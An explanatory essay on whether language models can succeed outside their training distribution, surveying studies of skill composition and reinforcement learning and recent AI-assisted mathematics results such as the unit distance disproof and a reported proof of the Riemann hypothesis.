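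| Item | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the correct direction in three of four cases, but it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York City when the actual result was a collapse. Keyword searches and a language model's reading of the data detected nothing. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, so even the two close predictions rely partly on hindsight.

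## When new combinations of familiar parts are within reach

If every recombination of training texts counts as inside the training distribution, nothing is outside it. The claim that models fail outside the distribution becomes testable when researchers specify, before the test, which ways of combining texts count as inside it.

### Fixing the operations and the number of steps

Let D be the training texts and O a set of operations that make new texts from old ones. The inside then grows in stages:

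1. Stage 0 is D.
2. Each later stage contains everything in the previous stage, plus whatever a single operation from O can make from it.

The closure of D under O is everything that turns up at some stage. If O has two operations, extracting a single token from a text and joining two texts end to end, then the closure contains every string made of tokens from D.

If O and a final stage n are chosen in advance, much less counts as inside the distribution. Suppose the operations are "rewrite one text in the form of another" and "translate a text into a language that occurs in D". Turning an English contract into a lullaby takes one step, and turning it into a Welsh lullaby takes two. With n = 1, the Welsh lullaby is outside the distribution, so a model that writes a good one counts against the claim that models fail outside it.

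Even a few familiar parts can combine in more ways than a training set can cover. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) describes a composite task as functions from a fixed set applied one after another. With ten functions, there are 100 possible two-step tasks and 10 billion possible ten-step tasks. Researchers can therefore train a model on some combinations and test it on others.

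### Random sets of skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested a single operation, combining k familiar skills in one short text on a given topic. For example, it asked for at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). Each skill had an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so a model had almost certainly seen it in training. The researchers picked the sets of skills at random.

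A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8.25 trillion sets of five. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a public training corpus, has at most 50 billion sentences. If every sentence showed a different set of five, the corpus would cover only 0.6% of the sets. A model that usually succeeds on random sets from such a list can't be doing so by recalling examples from its training data.

The actual test used 101 skills and 100 topics, though. That gives about 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, fewer than the number of sentences in the corpus, so the simple count isn't enough. Yu and colleagues rely instead on how rare the skills and topics are. If skills occur independently of each other, the share of combinations that the corpus contains is at most

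(frequency of a skill)ᵏ × (frequency of a topic) × (number of sentences)

With the 17 most common skills removed, the average frequencies are estimated at no more than 0.0144 for a skill and 0.0022 for a topic. At those frequencies, the corpus would contain about 7% of combinations of five skills and 0.1% of combinations of six. Under the strictest grading, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of combinations of five and 8% of combinations of six. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in the corpus, about 40% of its successes with five skills and 99% of those with six would have been new.

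The result for six skills is fairly convincing, but the result for five depends heavily on the assumption that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Skills from the same textbook chapter probably occur together more often than they would by chance. The scores come from at most 100 combinations for each number of skills, and a combination counted as a success if any of three attempts earned full marks. GPT-4 graded the attempts, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

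With more lenient grading, GPT-4's success rate fell steadily from 94% for two skills to 29% for six. The number of skills therefore predicts its errors well, but it may only measure difficulty. When the researchers took the test themselves, they needed more than seven minutes on average for a question with four skills.

#### Is there a penalty for novelty?

If a model has each of two skills with probability p, and the two are independent, it should solve a problem that needs both with probability p². A lower score would suggest that combining them causes additional errors. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) built such problems by having models and human experts combine two skills from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions. Success rates on the new questions were close to the square of those on MATH, so a model that solved half the MATH questions would solve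 about a quarter of the new ones. This suggests that the new pairings caused few additional errors, although ordinary MATH questions may need several skills too.

Newer models still lose some accuracy when a task combines skills. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) compared questions that need one skill with long tasks that mix several. Each of the eight frontier models did 4% to 10% worse on a skill when it was part of a mixed task, and the losses were largest for planning. The largest models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, lost only a few points. Mixed tasks also give a model more to keep track of, which could explain part of the loss.

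#### Practice at combining

Smaller models can get better at combining skills when trained on examples. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 14,000 texts that GPT-4 had written for Skill-Mix, each using one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. Other skills, such as logic and common sense, appeared only in single-skill texts.

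They then tested the model on sets of these other skills. Before fine-tuning, it earned full marks on 4% of sets of three. Training on single skills raised its success with one skill from 46% to 87%, but its success with three only to 5%. Training on texts with up to three skills raised its success with three to 37%, so the model had evidently learned something about combining skills that carried over to ones it had never seen combined. Its success rate after this training fell to 9% with four skills and 2% with five.

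### Which combinations a pattern matcher can reach

Skill-Mix shows that models can make new combinations, but it doesn't predict which ones they will get right. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for predicting this, called the coverage principle after the paper's earlier title. The rule applies to a learner whose only ability is to swap parts that have behaved identically in the training data.

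Suppose a learner answers questions about the staff of a leisure center, and each question gives a post, a day and a detail. "Pool, Monday, locker" means "What is the locker number of whoever works at the pool on Monday?" Answering takes two lookups, first the person and then the detail, but the person's name never appears in the training data. Ana works at the pool on Monday, the gate on Friday and the kiosk on Sunday, and the learner has seen these examples.

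| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| pool, Monday, locker | 14 |
| gate, Friday, locker | 14 |
| pool, Monday, bus | 7 |
| kiosk, Sunday, shoe size | 39 |

The learner can answer "gate, Friday, bus" in two steps:

1. "Pool, Monday" and "gate, Friday" have both occurred with "locker" and gave the same answer, so it treats them as interchangeable.
2. It replaces "gate, Friday" with "pool, Monday" and finds the answer, 7.

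Under the coverage principle, the model can't answer "kiosk, Sunday, bus". "Kiosk, Sunday" has occurred only with "shoe size", and "shoe size" has occurred with no other pair, so the data don't connect "kiosk, Sunday" to the other two pairs. Both lookups occurred in training, since one example required finding who works at the kiosk on Sunday and another required finding Ana's bus. Only their combination is new, so the question is in-distribution by the usual definition.

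A single match can mislead a learner: if Ben also takes bus 7, the learner may confuse him with Ana and give the wrong locker number. Chang and colleagues therefore call two parts k-equivalent if they have occurred in at least k shared contexts and led to the same answer in every one. The k-coverage of a training set is everything that can be reached from a training example by any number of swaps between k-equivalent parts. This still excludes a great deal, because the data have to support every swap.

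#### Testing the prediction

Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on two-step lookups like these, using 50 tokens and randomly filled tables, which have no regularities that would give the model another way to find the answers. From the training set alone, an algorithm measured how much evidence connected each test question to the training examples. With 10,000 training examples, the model learned the questions with more evidence much sooner. Accuracy on those with the least evidence improved only late in training, which ran for 50,000 passes through the data. All these questions combined familiar lookups, so the usual definition could not separate the easy ones from the hard ones.

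On questions that needed a lookup absent from the training data, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%. This only weakly supports the theory, because no learner could have guessed the contents of a random table.

They also proved that the number of examples a pattern matcher needs must grow roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k, where n is the number of tokens. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k increases. The measured exponent was 2.26, which means that doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. It stayed about the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so on these tasks a larger model did not make up for having less data. A different architecture, Mamba, also fell within the predicted range.

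The theory also predicts that models will fail when one part of the input affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the staff take different buses on different days. The day then affects both who is working and which bus that person takes, so "pool, Monday" and "gate, Friday" are no longer interchangeable, even though Ana works both shifts. GPT-2 failed to master a task with this structure even after training on about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible combinations of familiar lookups. Training a model to write down the intermediate result (in this example, the person's name) reduced the amount of data it needed but only partly solved the problem.

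Most real tasks have more structure than a random table. Chang and colleagues name two other ways to generalize. A learner can use a general property of a function, such as that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition, or apply the same operation in a new position. A model is therefore likely to fail on a question outside the coverage only if it can't generalize in either of these ways, which is hard to establish for a commercial model.

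#### New wording for an old function

Some combinations only look new. For example, sorting a word's letters and then keeping only the vowels gives the same result as keeping only the vowels and then sorting them, so a model trained on the first sequence can get the second right without combining anything. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that a combination should count as unseen only if it produces a new overall function from input to output.

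Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of string operations and tested them on other sequences. Models that wrote only the final answer got 4% right when none of the test sequences computed the same function as a training sequence, and 70% right when all of them did. On sequences of random lookup tables, where no two sequences computed the same function, the answer-only models got none right. Models trained to write out the intermediate results were nearly perfect.

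In these experiments, models that answered directly generalized only a little beyond the functions seen in training, while models that wrote out their steps generalized much further. In DataAlchemy's letter puzzles, models wrote out their steps and still failed on a new combination of two operations, likely because their training had less variety. They had seen only three combinations, whereas Pruthi and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the possible ones. Even with written steps, accuracy fell when operations appeared in positions where they had been rare in training.

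Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs. Its accuracy improved substantially on programs that did the same job as programs in the training data, but barely changed on programs that did a new job. They could not control how the programs differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the small experiments provide.

### Information spread over many documents

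The operations so far combine a few parts at a time, but training can also combine clues from thousands of documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". One distance places a city on a circle, and three usually fix its position. No document identified the city, and every known city in the training data was at least 2,000 km away from it. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing any reasoning.

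In another task, the model trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden function such as x + 14. It could often write the function as a line of Python and calculate its inverse, although no training example asked for either. The ability was unreliable, and the model never learned some of the functions.

One reader of the researchers' post found the results unsurprising because the model could already talk about Paris and about x + 14, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new name to an old concept. On this view, the model is limited to concepts it already has. Another reader worried that training could build each new connection on the previous one, steadily extending that limit. The experiments tested only single connections.

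One of the researchers replied to the first reader that the models learned to predict their training data much more reliably than they learned to state the rule behind it. Across models and functions, prediction accuracy on unfamiliar inputs correlated at only about 0.16 with success at writing the function's definition. A model can therefore have quite different chances of answering two questions about the same hidden function, and classifying that function as "inside" the training distribution doesn't show which question it is more likely to get right.

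Laura Ruis and colleagues studied ordinary pretraining data in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had more weight in training. They applied them to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million pretraining documents.

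For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple math problems, the most influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. A document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, often because it showed the method in formulas or code. This suggests that a forecaster should look for documents that contain the fact when a question is factual, and for documents that show the procedure when it is mathematical. But influence functions only approximate a document's effect, and the study covered a few easy kinds of problem and a small fraction of the training data.

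Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue for a stricter limit. Using a scale from education research, they argue that models reach "understand" but not "apply", which requires using a generalization on new items without being given that generalization. For example, a model shown "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" can answer 12, but they count this as understanding because the examples in the prompt point to the rule. They add that a test for "apply" must first rule out both memory and guidance from the context, which makes their limit hard to refute. But agents that work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it seem to exceed that limit.

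### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new combinations

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills in new ways or only makes them use the skills they already have more reliably ("sharpening"). Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the first view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

In a blog post on the same work, they say the main evidence for the second is that the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning shrinks when every model gets many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises p to 60% makes success on the first attempt 12 times as likely, but it raises the chance of success within 100 attempts by less than one percentage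 point. If this pattern holds generally, reinforcement learning is limited to solutions the model could already find through repeated attempts before that training.

#### Experiments with known skills

Yuan and colleagues made sure a model knew a set of functions that transform strings, such as f and g. Reinforcement learning then taught it to work out combinations like g(f(x)), including pairs it had not trained on and chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the separate skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects.

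*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* addresses the argument from repeated attempts more directly. The researchers pretrained a transformer on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Sharpening alone explains this poorly. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar setup where a program can check whether each replacement is a basic step, a valid shortcut or a mistake. The pretraining data contained only basic steps, so any valid shortcut is new.

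Other experiments found a much nearer limit. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic with disguised numbers, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, where each part needed the result of an earlier one. The model improved a great deal if its earlier training had included two-part problems, but not at all if that training had included only separate problems, even though it had the skills for every part.

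Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this result is in tension with Yuan's. The results may differ because the reinforcement learning started at different points. Yuan's model trained on pairs of functions before the researchers tested it on longer chains, while this model went straight from single problems to problems with at least three parts. A model that rarely completes a chain gets few useful rewards to learn from.

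#### Practice on parts and practice on wholes

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared practice on single-step tasks with practice on combined tasks. In a single-step task, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, it might then have to delete the first number and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

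Models trained on combined tasks got better at them and usually maintained or improved their performance on single steps. Training only on single steps improved those steps but gave little reliable help with combined tasks. The gap was widest for tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. Models stayed near-perfect on the single steps of these tasks, but those trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the full tasks.

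*OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but didn't reliably improve accuracy on problems that needed two of them together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In *Composition-RL* (2026), by contrast, training on prompts that joined two problems helped models with prompts that joined three.

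Most of these results fit the forecast that reinforcement learning helps a model with longer or different combinations if it has already practiced some combinations, but does little if it has practiced only the parts. Someone could make this forecast from a description of the training data, before testing the model. The forecast also fits the Skill-Mix experiment, where training on single skills barely helped with combining three.

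The forecast has an exception when the model learned nothing about the skills in pretraining. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) used a programming language for grid puzzles in which the base model had no ability. Training on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning did not extend the model's ability to combine operations. The paper attributes earlier successes partly to those models' exposure to the skills in pretraining. Examples that can be solved by a shortcut also teach little about combining operations, according to the paper, so a forecaster can't rely on the number of multi-step examples in a dataset.

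The arrangement of steps also matters, not just their number. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tests models on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models handled more numbers than in training and used arrangements they had not seen. But at the same depth, they remained worse at expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), than at other shapes. A model writes from left to right, so it may have to write the first number before it has worked out the rest. A closure that counts only operations and steps would treat all these expressions alike.

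## Programs and proofs described as recombination

Describing programs and proofs as recombination yields a prediction only if someone specifies before the test which operations count as recombination and how many steps are allowed. Sceptics of language models' strongest results have seldom done this. They look at a finished program or proof, recognize its parts, and conclude that it was inside the training distribution. They may be right about the parts, but they reach that conclusion too late to predict what the model could do.

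### A C compiler written in Rust

Claude used the programming language Rust to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions that a processor can run. Howard calls this interpolation because the training data contain both LLVM, a large open-source toolkit for building compilers, and a great deal of Rust code.

Howard gave this description after the compiler existed, but one can turn it into a rule that would have worked beforehand. Under this rule, a program counts as inside the distribution if the only step needed to produce it is rewriting a well-known kind of program in another well-known language. The rule predicts success with the compiler and with thousands of similar jobs. It excludes, for example, a compiler that relies on an optimization no existing compiler has.

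However, one step between whole programs amounts to many steps between their parts. Suppose a compiler has 1,000 functions and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of getting them all right on the first attempt is about 0.004%, so a forecaster who counted functions would have predicted failure from the same training data. But a model that can run its compiler on existing C programs and fix whatever breaks doesn't need to be right the first time. The easy supply of tests may be as good an explanation for the success as the presence of LLVM in the training data.

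### Answers that were already in print

In mathematics, people can check the narrowest version of the label by searching for an earlier solution. Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, left thousands of open questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists about 1,200 of them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced at Christmas 2025 that a language model had solved Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

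The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that mathematicians could at first laugh off such successes, because many early "solutions" consisted of finding an answer already in the literature. The 1977 paper gave the label independent support, since that paper exists whether or not a model finds it. But within days Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

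The same two people noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it a problem was open, so they learned to mislead it into treating the problem as easier. This observation is informal, but if it's right, one sentence in the prompt could determine whether the model fails on the same problem, which no measure of distance between the problem and the training text would predict.

Early success rates were low. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 of Bloom's open problems, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353. Someone who knew nothing about the training data could have predicted failure on all 353 and been right 97% of the time.

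### The unit distance problem

Later that month OpenAI announced an internal model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, and more slowly than n to any fixed power above 1. The model constructed sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero.

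Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 36 others at distance 65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 65 turns every distance of 65 into 1. Longer distances with the right prime factors occur in more directions, but they require a larger grid, so the gain is slight.

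Number theorists write the grid point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and call these numbers the Gaussian integers. They belong to a number field, a system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations, such as i or √5, to the fractions. A field's degree measures how much has been added, and the Gaussian integers' field has degree 2. The model used an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree.

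1. The whole numbers of each field form a lattice, a regular arrangement of points, in a space with f complex coordinates. Take a suitably scaled copy of it and keep the points inside a box.
2. Fix a few ordinary primes. In a field of higher degree, each of them splits into more factors. Combining these factors in different ways gives many lattice elements whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate.
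3. Adding such an element to a lattice point gives another lattice point one unit away in every coordinate.
4. Keep one coordinate and discard the rest. A complex coordinate is a point on a plane, so the result is a flat set of points that still has all those unit distances.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof. The number of points is at most Bᶠ, and twice the number of pairs is at least Aᶠ, where A and B stay fixed as f grows. The exponent is then log A / log B, which exceeds 1 whenever A is larger than B. With A = 11 and B = 10, it would be 1.04. The exponent in the simplified proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any excess is enough to refute the conjecture.

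In most sequences of fields, the lattices become too sparse as the degree rises, and A falls below B. A theorem Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s gives sequences where this doesn't happen. The parts of the proof were already in the literature. Other mathematicians had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used an argument related to the second step for a different purpose.

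#### How near was it?

Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who comment on the proof, explains why having the parts did not make the combination easy to find. The obvious way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one other field and take ever larger sets of points from it. Every choice of field gives the same bound as Erdős's, so the choice appears not to matter. The bound improves only when the box stays the same size and the degree of the field grows. Someone working outwards from the known construction in small steps would have seen no progress and had good reason to stop.

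Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree, without success, and stopped. He had considered increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He also warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

The others judge the originality differently. Arul Shankar concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". He read the model's reasoning and found that it had mostly looked for a counterexample, although experts widely believed the conjecture. It quickly tried ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Bloom was very surprised by the news, but less so once he learned that the construction was a "natural, albeit highly non-trivial" generalization of the old one. He says a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem to find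 it, try to disprove something Erdős believed, keep believing that other number fields could work, and know enough class field theory to finish.

Daniel Litt calls the solution clever and natural, and says it is the first autonomous AI result he finds exciting in itself. He suspects that such problems stay open because specialists settle on a wrong belief or don't know the tools of another field. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but that they had no particular reason to look.

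Gowers tries to measure the distance by imagining the shortest series of hints from which experts could rebuild a proof. He scores the proof's difficulty as roughly 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the experts need once they have them. He uses 2ᵏ because experts without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible ones. For the unit distance proof, his hints are to look for a counterexample, to generalize the best known construction, and (from Sawin) to let the degree of the fields increase while the primes stay bounded. Sawin doubted that the third hint would quite be enough. Gowers guesses that the hints are short in total, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier human proof of a related conjecture would have needed much longer ones.

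This is a much better definition of distance than "outside the training distribution", because two people who disagreed about a distance could settle it by counting. But they need the finished proof to count, so they can't use the definition to predict which open problems a model will solve. They could use it to predict results on problems that people solved after the model's training ended, provided that experts wrote the hints before seeing the model's attempts.

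None of the nine had called the solution a recombination beforehand. Most experts thought no counterexample existed. In April, Bloom had put the problem on a list of Erdős's ten best, expecting AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, and was surprised that it took only a month.

### Gowers's prediction

On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results, including the first example of a non-sofic group, which group theorists had sought for years. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Gowers responded with an argument about what models should be bad at and why, which is less common in this debate.

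Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, starts from two undisputed strengths. Models know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to make many failed attempts. They should therefore do well on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. They should do worse where success depends on what he calls a "nose", the ability to sense which directions are worth pursuing.

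If a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers ten plausible directions, there are 10²⁰ possible paths. A mathematician whose judgement cuts the ten directions to two has about a million to search. A fast machine can make up for poor judgement on a short proof, but not on a long one with many branches.

He expects models to be poor at judging which directions are fruitful because published proofs leave out how they were found, so the training data contains few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions. He adds that a system able to search by brute force gains little from learning to prune. His evidence that current models lacked this judgement was informal. GPT-5.6 Pro kept offering him approaches that looked promising until he thought about them. It also reported reducing his question to a narrower one, sometimes five times in a row without visible progress.

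As an explanation from training data should, this one identifies something scarce in the text without looking at a model's answers and gives a reason why the scarcity should matter. Its weakness is that pretraining text isn't the only source of examples, because reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts. Gowers notes that human mathematicians acquire their judgement mostly by doing research rather than by reading about it, and a model trained this way is doing something similar. He suggests penalizing dead ends during training to see whether that helps.

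Gowers says he would change his mind, and be confident that models had cleared the hurdle, if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 proof on the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many cards from the game SET can lie on the table without containing a set, for decks whose cards have more and more features. The 2016 proof was short, used an unexpected method, and greatly improved the previous bounds.

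The test rules out some outcomes, but only Gowers can apply it, and he concedes that a surprising idea might still be somewhere in the training data. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts an argument over that point whenever such a proof arrives. Gowers also didn't expect his hurdle to last. He thought models might well acquire a nose within a year or two, so neither a quick success nor a short delay would be strong evidence against his view.

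In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (September 2026) wrote that models can clearly prove interesting theorems without the insights his research group had sought into how people prove them. This is a large concession about the value of imitating human methods, but whether the cap-set test has been met is a separate question, and he does not appear to have answered it publicly.

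### Which of 4,000 problems would fall?

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, of October 6, reported results on a much larger scale, from an internal model. The model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 722 papers on 372 problems, and report that 63% of these problems were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted and fully solved about 6%.

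A batch of this size suits a forecast well because one procedure produced nearly all the results, using an average of about three hours of ordinary computing for each. But calculating an AUROC requires failures as well as successes, and the papers cover only the 372 solved problems. To test a ranking by rarity in the training text, or by number of hints, a forecaster would also need a list of the 3,600 or so problems the model did not solve. Nobody seems to have published such a ranking before the release.

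One looser expectation was that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, since the unit distance result and most of the other famous successes had taken that form. Gowers had reported the pattern in August but doubted that it reflected a special ability. Only 78 of the 372 results in the release are counterexamples, which supports his doubt.

Quanta Magazine attributed the run of solved Erdős problems largely to their subjects, number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which had been more accessible to models than other fields. Litt wrote in May that AI had so far had minimal impact on his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, and that he didn't expect this to last. By October the results covered most broad areas of mathematics. That fits Litt's forecast, but he gave no reason for the forecast, so its success doesn't test any theory about training data.

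#### A proof without new concepts

The release included a result about the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their real parts lie between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8. Before this, nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width within that range. For numbers up to 10¹⁶, the result limits the error in the predicted count of primes to very roughly 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would limit it to 10⁸.

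Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but that this one needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof partly uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues also rate its originality low, apart from a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers with particular factors). The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

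These judgements make it hard to use recombination to predict whether a model will succeed. If asked in September whether known ideas could be combined to prove this result, an expert would probably have said no, put the problem outside the training distribution, and predicted that a model would fail. In October the same expert could read the proof and put the problem inside, although the training data had not changed. Experts learned that known ideas were enough by reading the proof, which they had because the model had succeeded.

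Another result in the release makes it harder to identify the parts that a model recombines. The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which a list of the theorems in the training data would have omitted. A forecaster therefore also has to count the intermediate results a model can prove.

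### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with a more general version. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean community has verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

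Most of what is known about the ideas comes from the letter Alpöge published with the proof. The argument derives from one Stepanov used for an analogous statement about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. For example, the polynomial (x − 2)³ vanishes three times at 2, and one can detect this by differentiating it. There is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers, which had kept the argument from carrying over to them.

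Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and found the right situation in which to use them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of theta lifts, an existing way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift standing in for one more order of vanishing. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, so its length grows with X. Alpöge expects that proposal alone to astonish other mathematicians.

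The proof used an old argument, a known operation and at least one surprising decision about how to use it. It is unclear how much of the rest is original. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics Claude supplied. He expects others to simplify the proof a great deal, which may make it look more or less original than it does now.

The training data may not have contained all the starting material. Alpöge's timeline begins with an AI-produced argument in the style of Stepanov, from OpenAI's October release. The argument was probably too recent for Claude's pretraining, so it presumably entered the context from Alpöge or from something Claude looked up.

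No forecast based on the training distribution seems to have covered this result, but other forecasts did. Just before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus put a proof at about 2035. Mowshowitz warns that such figures lag because forecasters don't keep updating them, though he doubts that up-to-date ones would have been close to 2026. In one test, Claude itself estimated the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

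Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as a sign to watch for. This answers a fair worry about the earlier successes, that AI might be solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. It leaves open how much a model could have done without a mathematician who had prepared for this problem since his student days.

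### Human discovery as recombination

If these proofs are recombinations, so is much of what people do. According to Quanta Magazine, James Maynard kept failing to improve a bound connected with prime numbers until, on a plane in 2020, he wondered whether tools from harmonic analysis might help. Larry Guth, an expert in those tools, was thinking along the same lines but did not know the number theory. They combined their knowledge and broke a long-standing record, and nobody takes this as evidence that they can't do anything new.

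People also recombine what models produce. Within weeks of the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which concerns how sums and products of numbers grow.

In the widest sense, every proof is a recombination of a few axioms by fixed rules. Any proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit that description, just as it would have in 1859, when Riemann stated the hypothesis. Limiting the number of steps doesn't help much, since a proof of 17 million lines is hard to place within a few steps of the training data.

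The comparison with people doesn't show that models have no limits. A defender of Howard can accept that Maynard and Guth recombined known tools and still hold that a few human discoveries, perhaps including the cap-set proof, went beyond recombination. Howard allows for this when he separates combining remembered things from moving beyond them. To use the distinction, someone would have to sort human discoveries into the two kinds by a rule that other people could apply, then apply the same rule to open problems.

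A defender could also argue that people need far less reading and far fewer attempts than models do to find a good combination. Gowers expects any remaining human advantage to be in efficiency, rather than in things that models cannot do at all. Researchers could measure this advantage by recording the number of attempts, including failed ones, and the computing time behind each result. But OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems.

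## Predicting failure without reference to the training data

A forecast of where a model will fail doesn't have to use information about its training data. Someone could have tried to predict which of the 4,000 mathematics problems OpenAI's model attempted it would get wrong, using the skills each problem requires, weaker models' results on similar problems, or the model's own confidence. If such forecasts work, failures are predictable whether or not the training distribution explains them.

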